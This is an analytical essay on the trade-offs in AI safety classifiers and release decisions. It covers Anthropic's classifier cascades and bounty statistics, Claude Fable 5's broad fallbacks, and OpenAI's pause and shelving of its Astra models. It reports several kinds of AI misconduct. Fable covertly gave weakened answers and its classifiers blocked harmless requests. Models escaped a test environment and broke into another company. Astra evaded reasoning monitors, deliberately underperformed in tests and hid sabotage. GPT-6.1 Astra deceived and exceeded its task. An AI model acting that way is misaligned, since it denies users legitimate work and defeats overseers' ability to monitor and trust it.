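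The third system is a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the ones it flags, about 10% of traffic, to a classifier roughly three times its size. Only the larger one can trigger a refusal. When the small classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the system uses a little more compute and the user still gets an answer, so Anthropic could set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the small classifier. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the compute further.

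The fourth system, which Anthropic calls production grade, replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of the many internal numbers a language model computes for each word it reads or writes, trained to be high when an exchange is harmful. It adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced those numbers. Of every million queries, the probe escalates about 55,000 (5.5%) to the larger classifier, and about 500 are refused. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. The other 945,000 queries are not sent to the larger classifier, so it cannot correct the probe's misses among them.

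### Thresholds set by a refusal rate

For the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. With a single classifier, this amounts to scoring every conversation and setting the threshold just below the highest-scoring 0.1%. They calibrated the third system's larger classifier the same way, as if it worked alone. They don't state a refusal target for the fourth system.

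Calibration makes classifiers easier to compare. If one classifier catches more attacks than another but also refuses more often, it may be better at recognising harm or just stricter. Once both refuse the same share of a reference set, the difference in attacks caught reflects their accuracy.

Anthropic capped refusals and then sought as much protection as it could get, whereas Safe RLHF limits harm. Sharma and colleagues set three explicit caps in 2025. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns, refuse at most 5% of those with one turn, and add at most 5 percentage points to refusals on OR-Bench, a test of harmless prompts that look harmful. Among the thresholds that met all three caps, the researchers chose the ones that caught the most attacks.

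A cap on refusals, like a cap on harm, implies an exchange rate between refusals and harm. Neither team explains why it chose its caps rather than caps half or twice as large.

Capping the refusal rate on one set of conversations also does not determine the rate on another. The three systems calibrated on WildChat later refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of real queries.

### The dominance test

To measure robustness, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each system. Anthropic counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table shows computing use relative to the previous generation, and lower is better in every column.

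| System | Relative computing overhead | Serious weaknesses per thousand test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The two-stage cascade beats the first two systems on every measure. Its lead over the exchange classifier is negligible on weaknesses and refusals, but it uses less than a fifth as much compute. The production-grade system also beats the last-generation system on every measure, but it refuses about 140 more queries per million than the cascade. Choosing between the cascade and the production-grade system therefore requires deciding how much improvement on the other measures would justify the extra refusals.

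Cunningham and colleagues write that the production-grade system "achieves the best trade-off between robustness, inference overhead, and refusal rates", and elsewhere describe its refusal rate as acceptable. Whether the trade-off is the best depends on how much computing or security they would give up to avoid a refusal, which they do not say.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production-grade system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. If 3.5 on the table's scale equals that 1%, the cascade's 27.8 equals about 8%, so switching from the cascade to the production-grade system saves about 7% of the computing needed to run the model. For every million queries, that is enough to answer 70,000 more, or 500 for each of the 140 extra refusals. If answering a query cost one cent, the production-grade system would be the better choice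 on these two attributes as long as each extra refusal did less than $5 of harm.

That judgement seems reasonable for someone who rewords a question and carries on, but it is more doubtful for a toxicologist who loses a day's work.

Refusals are harder to weigh against security, because the table counts weaknesses per thousand *test* queries, and almost all of those came from people trying to break the system. Taken at face value, the table shows 3.7 fewer weaknesses per million test queries for the production-grade system. If 1% of real queries came from equally determined attackers, Anthropic would be accepting about 3,800 extra refusals to avoid one serious weakness, or about 38,000 if only 0.1% did.

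Google DeepMind has published the weights it gives to different errors in a similar problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks and judged them by a weighted average of their error rates. Blocking ordinary harmless prompts has a weight of 50, missing attacks 5, and blocking harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. They explain that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt, but can accept occasionally flagging a security question.

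Because these weights apply to rates, blocking one more percentage point of ordinary prompts counts as much as missing ten more percentage points of attacks. If 10 of every million prompts were attacks, blocking 10,000 ordinary prompts would count as much as missing one attack. Security professionals might well object to the weight of 2, and they can because it is published. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, though the product may use different weights.

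### Five finds against one

Kramár and colleagues also warn readers to be careful about ranking the operating points they plot, because most have overlapping confidence intervals. The options in Anthropic's table are hard to rank for a similar reason. The table gives no confidence intervals, and its last two robustness figures are based on five weaknesses in 569,000 queries and one in 198,000.

The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If a system would yield λ finds on average in a given number of queries, the probability of exactly k finds is

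P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!.

A 95% interval contains the values of λ that are plausible given the observed count. For one find, the upper end is 5.57, the λ at which the probability of one find or none would be 2.5%. Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives 0.0281 finds per thousand. The lower end is the λ at which the probability of one or more finds would be 2.5%, divided by the same number of queries.

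| System | Model it guarded | Weaknesses found | Test queries | 95% interval, per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

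All four intervals overlap, and the production-grade system's interval contains the whole of the cascade's. Overlap alone does not prove that two systems are equally robust, so the last two need a direct comparison. If they were equally robust, each of their six weaknesses would have had a 26% chance of turning up in the production-grade system, which received 26% of the queries. One or none would turn up there 51% of the time, so the data give no reason to prefer either system on security. Anthropic would need nearly 8 million test queries on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the table.

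The evidence for the earlier step is better. The three systems that read prompt and answer together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. That figure overstates the certainty, because the Poisson model treats finds as independent, and a tester who finds one weakness may soon find a variation on it.

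The tests also changed between systems. Before testing the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on. Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money from narrow attacks to universal ones. Testers no longer had to spend credits on queries. Practice material and bigger prizes should make weaknesses easier to find, which would make the newer systems look worse than they are. Free queries could have the opposite effect if people sent more of them with less thought.

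The guarded models also differ, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this to matter much, because the 2025 work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But the production-grade system's probe reads the guarded model's internal activations, so its classifier is not fully separate from the model.

One finding outside the table shows how much the test results depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

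### Why 0.38% and 0.073% measure different things

Anthropic describes the production-grade system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% figure from 2025. But the table lists the previous generation's refusal rate as 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third.

The two older figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. The classifier covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of all real queries that a later system refused. That system also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A conversation can contain many queries, so one refusal raises a per-conversation rate more than a per-query rate.

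Choosing a different baseline can also make the improvement look larger. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Measured from that baseline, the drop would be 97%. A like-for-like test would run the old and new classifiers on the same queries.

That test would also help to decide between the cascade and the production-grade system, whose refusal rates differ by 140 per million but were measured on different traffic. Anthropic measured the production-grade system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the classifier judged real queries but its verdicts had no effect. If that month's users asked more about chemistry, or included more attackers, the rate would have risen without any change in the classifier. The rates also include queries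 that the system was right to refuse, although Anthropic calls them harmless. A shadow run of both systems on the same month of traffic, with people checking a sample of the refusals, could show that the production-grade system doesn't actually refuse 140 more harmless queries per million, in which case it might dominate after all.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get refused. On chemistry questions from ordinary users, the 2025 classifiers blocked 3.4% of queries that the model itself would have answered. On graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, a science test, they wrongly flagged 26%. Cunningham and colleagues say, without giving a figure, that their probe flags harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers do. If scientific questions made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the production-grade system would refuse 5%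 of them and the cascade 3.6%. That gap of 1.4 percentage points matters more to a chemist than the overall gap of 140 refusals per million queries matters to other users. Anthropic could have reported the refusal rate on scientific questions in a separate column.

### How far engineering can remove a trade-off

Better engineering made the choice between the last two systems much easier, whichever is right. Between the previous generation and the production-grade system, overhead fell by a factor of 29 and refusals by a third, with no sign of weaker security. Kramár and colleagues found something similar at Google DeepMind. When they consulted a language model only about cases where the probe was unsure, the combination had a lower weighted error than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large.

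Some trade-offs will remain no matter how much engineering is done. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) proves this for a simplified world in which an AI advises a defender and an attacker without knowing which of them is asking. In that world, any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

In an invented example, a guard can watch one of two doors, with $3,000 behind the first and $1,000 behind the second, and a thief will try one of them. The guard does best to watch the first door three-quarters of the time, which limits the average loss to $750 whichever door the thief picks. The thief does best to try the first door only a quarter of the time. Both can work this out without help when there are only two doors, but with thousands of options on each side, the hard part is finding which ones are worth using. If the AI publishes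 the guard's best plan, the thief can see which options matter and then find his own best plan much more easily, by solving a set of linear equations.

The theorem says that three conditions cannot all hold: the AI always gives the defender enough information to work out her best plan; in at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out his best plan; and the same advice, with everything needed to interpret it, is available to both. Any two of the conditions are compatible, provided that the attacker cannot find his best plan in every game without help.

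The proof assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power, that the two sides meet only once, and that the attacker can solve linear equations and calculate anything the defender can. It covers almost all games of this type, except those with certain exact ties. The two sides' interests are rarely strictly opposed in real conflicts, but Mattsson and colleagues say they chose games where they are because helpfulness and harm have precise definitions there.

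The result rules out only perfect help. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game with four equally likely situations, where information about two of them is useful only to the defender and information about the other two only to the attacker. An AI that reveals everything leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, the same as if it had said nothing. If it gives information only in the first two situations, her payoff rises to 3/4 and the attacker gains nothing from the advice. OpenAI's safe completions are meant to work similarly, by leaving out dangerous detail. The theorem does not establish how much helpfulness a developer must give up in practice.

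It also does not cover compute use or classifiers that misjudge a plainly harmless question, so it gives no reason why a fifth Anthropic system could not beat the other four in every column. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that some models cannot be made safe by external filters that use less compute than the model. They concede that the models they construct may be contrived, and their proof does not cover filters that read a model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does.

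The trade-off that Mattsson and colleagues describe appears when a chemist and a poisoner type the same words, because no classifier can tell them apart from the words alone. A developer can still remove the third condition by learning more about who is asking, for instance by vetting users, asking follow-up questions or, as some companies already do, giving approved organisations access first. Mattsson and colleagues expect attackers to pose as defenders whenever the advice is worth the effort.

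## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra: release behind broad safeguards or wait

A developer whose classifiers cannot yet distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones can release a model but block most requests on a dangerous subject, or hold the model back until the classifiers improve. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this choice in the summer of 2026, with models unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June behind safeguards it described as stricter than ideal. OpenAI paused part of its work on a model named Astra in August, released it in September, and then shelved the next version.

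In April, Anthropic had held back an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and offered it only to organisations that defend important software, through a programme named Project Glasswing. It hoped to open such models to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and two months later it decided that they were.

### Fable 5's changing settings

Anthropic launched one model under two names on June 9. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Fable's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most requests about biology and chemistry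 went to the older model whether or not they looked dangerous, because Anthropic wanted to release Fable soon "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

The setting then changed several times.

| Date in 2026 | What ordinary users got | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5, with nearly all biology sent to Opus 4.8 | Release quickly and refine the safeguards later |
| June 12 | No access | Compliance with US export controls |
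| July 1 | Fable 5 again, with more harmless coding requests flagged | Block a weakness that outside researchers had reported |
| August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A better classifier for harmless biology |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with safeguards on biology and cybersecurity | Prevent certain high-risk tasks |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2, with safeguards in the same two fields | Make the model available to all users |

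The June suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

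Anthropic then worked with the government on an improved classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

On Anthropic's account, that trade is hard to justify by the direct risk of misuse alone. Its tests had found that many weaker models could produce the results in the Amazon report, so a miss of this kind would have done little extra harm. Accepting the additional false positives probably did, however, end a suspension that had kept Fable from every customer for nearly three weeks. The government evidently saw more danger, but Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details, so outsiders cannot compare the two judgements.

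The August change is easier to defend. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give clinicians more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

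The effect of an 85% cut on total fallbacks depends on how many of them concerned biology, which is not given. If biology triggered a fallback in 2 of every 100 sessions and other subjects did so in 3, the total would have dropped from 5 to 3.3. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish how often it fails to. If the new classifier misses no more than the old one, it is a strict improvement. If it misses more, Anthropic accepted some extra risk in return for fewer false positives, which may have been right but is not a strict improvement.

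### The safety margin

Anthropic explains its strict settings by describing a spectrum of requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Because a classifier sometimes misjudges where a request falls, Anthropic sets the boundary well inside the harmless range, so Fable answers only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

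The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, because one that shifts the boundary only slightly yields answers that were unlikely to be dangerous anyway. Anthropic said at the end of June that the jailbreaks reported so far had reached only the margin or the ambiguous requests just beyond it.

In a later post on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic divided requests into four categories.

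| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, exporting stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
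| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with occasional false positives |

A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems with permission, to find weak points before a criminal does. Anthropic acknowledges that this work is routine for security professionals and that only the person's identity and authorisation separate it from a crime, but the classifier has no access to either.

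The safety margin is mostly the third category, with some of the fourth. Debugging is in the fourth, yet the July classifier flags it more often, so a programmer can learn from the list what Anthropic intends but not how often Fable will answer. Publishing a rate for each category would fix this. It would also help outsiders estimate the exchange rate, which is hard to do when "a large fraction" could mean 30% or 80%.

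The list also affects what counts as a mistake. In its August post, Anthropic describes false positives as cases where a classifier flags content outside its scope. A virologist's request for help with a vaccine is inside the scope, so blocking it counts as correct. The block harms her as much as it would harm a student whose harmless question the classifier misread, so a developer that counts only the student's case will understate the harm its safeguards do to legitimate users.

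### Sending a request to a weaker model

Anthropic calls an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience" than a refusal from Fable. The threshold rule for a single request can be extended to include this third choice. As before, C_FP is the cost of refusing a harmless request, C_FN the cost of fully answering a harmful one, and p the probability of harm. Suppose that falling back on a harmless request costs only a fraction *a* of what refusing it would, and that the weaker model does a fraction *b* of the harm when the request is harmful. Fallback is then cheaper than a full answer when

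p / (1 − p) > a × C_FP / ((1 − b) × C_FN),

and refusal is cheaper than fallback when

p / (1 − p) > (1 − a) × C_FP / (b × C_FN).

The left-hand side is the odds that the request is harmful. With the invented exchange rate of 5,000, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.05, a developer that could only answer or refuse would refuse once the odds passed 1 to 5,000. If it could fall back on the weaker model, it should start diverting requests to that model at odds of about 1 to 47,500 and refuse only above about 1 to 278. False positives that do little harm therefore justify a far wider safety margin. The range in which the weaker model answers exists only if *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, since otherwise that model is either too poor a substitute or too dangerous itself.

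Both fractions depend on the weaker model. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as Fable's fallback for biology. A more capable fallback reduces the loss to legitimate users but may give more help to malicious ones, although Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable in biology.

The loss to users also varies with the task. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable, with fallback switched on, scored four points above Opus 4.8 on a general index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A user asking a short question may not notice the difference. Anthropic says that Fable's lead grows with the length and complexity of the task, so a scientist planning months of experiments could lose most of the new model's benefit.

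### Access for people whom Anthropic has checked

Vetting users lowers the probability that a request is harmful. If 1 in 1,000 requests to write an exploit comes from a criminal, the developer should refuse them all, given the same exchange rate of 5,000 and no fallback. If vetting keeps out 99% of the criminals and admits every professional, about 1 in 100,000 of the remaining requests is harmful, and the developer should answer them.

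Anthropic built its tiers on this principle. At launch, Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so each group would get extra access only in its own field. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model, only vetted individuals and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026). By November, Anthropic had expanded its verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

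Vetting can also exclude legitimate researchers and admit attackers. The biology programme was to begin with a small number of researchers, so many qualified people would have to wait. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than people at large companies. A determined attacker may also pass the check or steal an approved user's account. Anthropic could report how many people apply, how many it accepts and how long they wait. How much Fable's safeguards hinder a biologist depends more on those numbers than on the overall fallback rate.

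### Complaints and one reversal

Users began to report odd fallbacks on the first day. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) collects reports from a developer who typed only "hi", an immunology professor whose use of the word "cancer" triggered the biology classifier, a botanist calculating photosynthesis, and a developer checking their own code for security flaws. These are anecdotes, and people rarely post about requests that went smoothly. But a greeting has no plausible connection to the dangers the classifiers cover, so even a very cautious developer would have no reason to block it.

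Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards would frustrate some users and promised to narrow them as fast as it could. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, tried to replace anecdotes about false positives with a rate. It put harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It cautions that its results describe a single moment, because Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. Outside tests of any company's deployment point have the same problem, since without a dated log of changes nobody outside the company can tell which version was tested.

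The strongest objections concerned a restriction that users could not see. Anthropic had also limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models by having it give deliberately weakened answers without notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers found the policy in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

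A low rate was little comfort, because a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, ask another company's model or apply for access, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it or conclude that the idea itself was bad. Even users whom the policy never affected had to wonder whether it had. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that the visible filters were within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its principles, but objects to the hidden one.

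Critics also pointed to a conflict of interest. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic was reserving its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Both claims can be true, but Anthropic could benefit directly from slowing a rival's research. Such a restriction therefore needs a more thorough justification than blocking a biologist, which loses Anthropic a customer's goodwill and brings it no obvious commercial benefit.

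Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make this safeguard visible too. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said. Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Anthropic's reasons for not waiting

Two months after the launch, Anthropic said it could have held Fable back until its safeguards had made much more progress, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It chose instead to release the model with a very broad biology classifier so that people in other fields could use it in the meantime. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology because it thought Fable could give a malicious actor help unavailable anywhere else, and misuse could be catastrophic.

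On usefulness alone, releasing Fable early behind a broad classifier was better for nearly everyone than waiting. A biologist whose requests go to Opus 4.8 is about as well off as if Anthropic had released nothing, and other users get Fable sooner. The August update came 59 days after launch, and the model was suspended for 19 of them, so people outside biology had about 40 more days with it than if Anthropic had waited for that update.

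Waiting could still have been the better choice if misuse that slipped past the classifiers, in biology or any other field, added enough risk during those 40 days. Anthropic published evidence on how hard such misuse would be. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. In one external partner's tests, Fable complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

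These results show that Fable was difficult to misuse, but calculating expected harm also requires estimates of how many capable attackers would try and how much damage each success would do. Anthropic gives neither estimate in its launch post, redeployment post or biology update. It also doesn't say in these posts how many false positives it would accept to prevent one serious misuse, or name the person who made the decision. "Weeks or months" is also a wide range, and a six-month delay is a much greater sacrifice than a two-week delay for the same improvement.

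Some of the written record is better because it lets readers see that wording changed and why. The Fable 5 system card includes a dated list of corrections, in which Anthropic (2026) notes, for instance, that on June 25 it changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text.

Anthropic and its partners have also begun to grade how bad a miss is. The draft scale in Anthropic's post on cybersecurity safeguards has five levels, from 0 for an informational finding to 4 for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. The scale doesn't specify how many false positives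 are worth accepting to avoid a level 3 miss, but it separates misses that would otherwise all have the same C_FN in the threshold rule.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI spent longer on a similar problem. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

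At this level, the framework requires strong safeguards during development as well as before release, since a model could escape or do damage during testing. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

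OpenAI had a recent reason to worry about testing. In July it disclosed that some of its models, though not Astra, had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on the slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28.

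In the same post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it checked. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the monitors' most serious type of alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI would rather lose some research time than let the activity continue when nobody knows whether the alarm is real.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It also judged that the safeguards met its criterion for release, which was that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released the model two days later. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. The resulting delay for users can't be calculated because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date.

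OpenAI also restricted Astra at first. It gave the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so keeping the group small had a commercial cost.

OpenAI warned that the extra checks on ordinary users could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but in software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops. Asking the user is another option between allowing and blocking an action. It suits cases where the model has misunderstood its instructions, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants the harmful action.

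### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several measures of misuse and misbehaviour.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused in tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
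| Ability to control its written reasoning, which monitors rely on | Lower | Higher |

The first row shows a large drop in the share of these requests that were missed, from 41% to 8.5%. That alone does not show that the remaining risk was small. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a request that gets past the model's own training is still subject to classifiers and account monitoring. The combined failure rate of all these layers matters more than the rate for any one of them.

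The zero in the second row comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident. The test gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks with tempting ways to cheat planted in them, while the production safeguards were either switched off or monitoring without intervening. Even with no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 3% after 100 tests, or 0.3% after 1,000. The models might also behave differently if they recognised the test.

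Astra does worse than Sol in the last row. AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI's monitors check it for signs of wrongdoing. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI calls Astra a Pareto improvement on safe answers and needless refusals, but it is not a Pareto improvement over Sol if monitorability also counts.

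OpenAI justifies accepting this loss by arguing that Astra tries to break the rules less often. That is a reasonable trade if the measured improvement in behaviour is real and lasts. But later measurements of behaviour are less trustworthy when a model is better at hiding its intentions. OpenAI takes the trend seriously and says it needs auditing methods that don't rely on written reasoning.

In its August and September posts on Astra, OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" with a probability or an amount of harm. Outsiders can see that most results improved and that OpenAI considered them good enough, but not which results would have led it to wait another month.

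### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking with the user.

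When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That strength also makes exceeding instructions or lying about results more dangerous, because someone who leaves an agent to work alone is less likely to notice.

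Anthropic's approach to Fable would have been a poor fit here because deception can occur in any task, from booking travel to writing code. A classifier can identify biology requests well enough to send most of them elsewhere, but blocking one subject would not prevent deception. OpenAI could have relied on its monitors to stop unauthorised actions, but it had already said of GPT-6 Astra that such monitors could not replace good alignment. The evidence on hidden reasoning was a further reason for caution. When a fault affects every kind of task, the only cautious option may be to delay or cancel the release.

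The decision is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's release criteria could change a commercial plan. Outsiders could learn more from it if they knew what the threshold was, how far short GPT-6.1 fell, and how GPT-6 Astra had scored on the same tests. A small shortfall would suggest that OpenAI applies its criteria firmly, since a large one would have made the decision easier.

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI describes them as an aspiration for AI, whose complexity makes them hard to achieve. *Managing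 frontier AI risk*, from November, divides OpenAI's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after public release.

### What rivals do

Both companies made these choices while competing with each other and preparing to go public. Competition can affect a deployment point for a commercial reason, because a delay may lose customers to a rival, and for a safety reason, because a rival's model may change how much harm the company's own model does.

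The invented settings A and B illustrate the second effect. Suppose a missed harmful request counts as 20,000 units of harm, so that the stricter setting B is better. A rival then releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards, and four-fifths of the attackers could use that model instead. A miss now adds only 4,000 units of harm that would not have happened otherwise. Setting A's total falls to 4,500 and B's to 5,400, so the looser setting A is now better, even though the developer's own model has not changed.

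This argument has influenced policy at both companies. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic argues in its revised policy that one developer pausing while others continued without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

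OpenAI attached conditions to that clause. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition addresses the argument's main weakness, which is that the rival can use it too. Each company could loosen its safeguards in response to the other and truthfully say that its latest step added little harm, while attackers gained access to increasingly capable models. If OpenAI always stays stricter than the company it is responding to, it can't loosen its safeguards past that company's, but it can still loosen them each time that company does.

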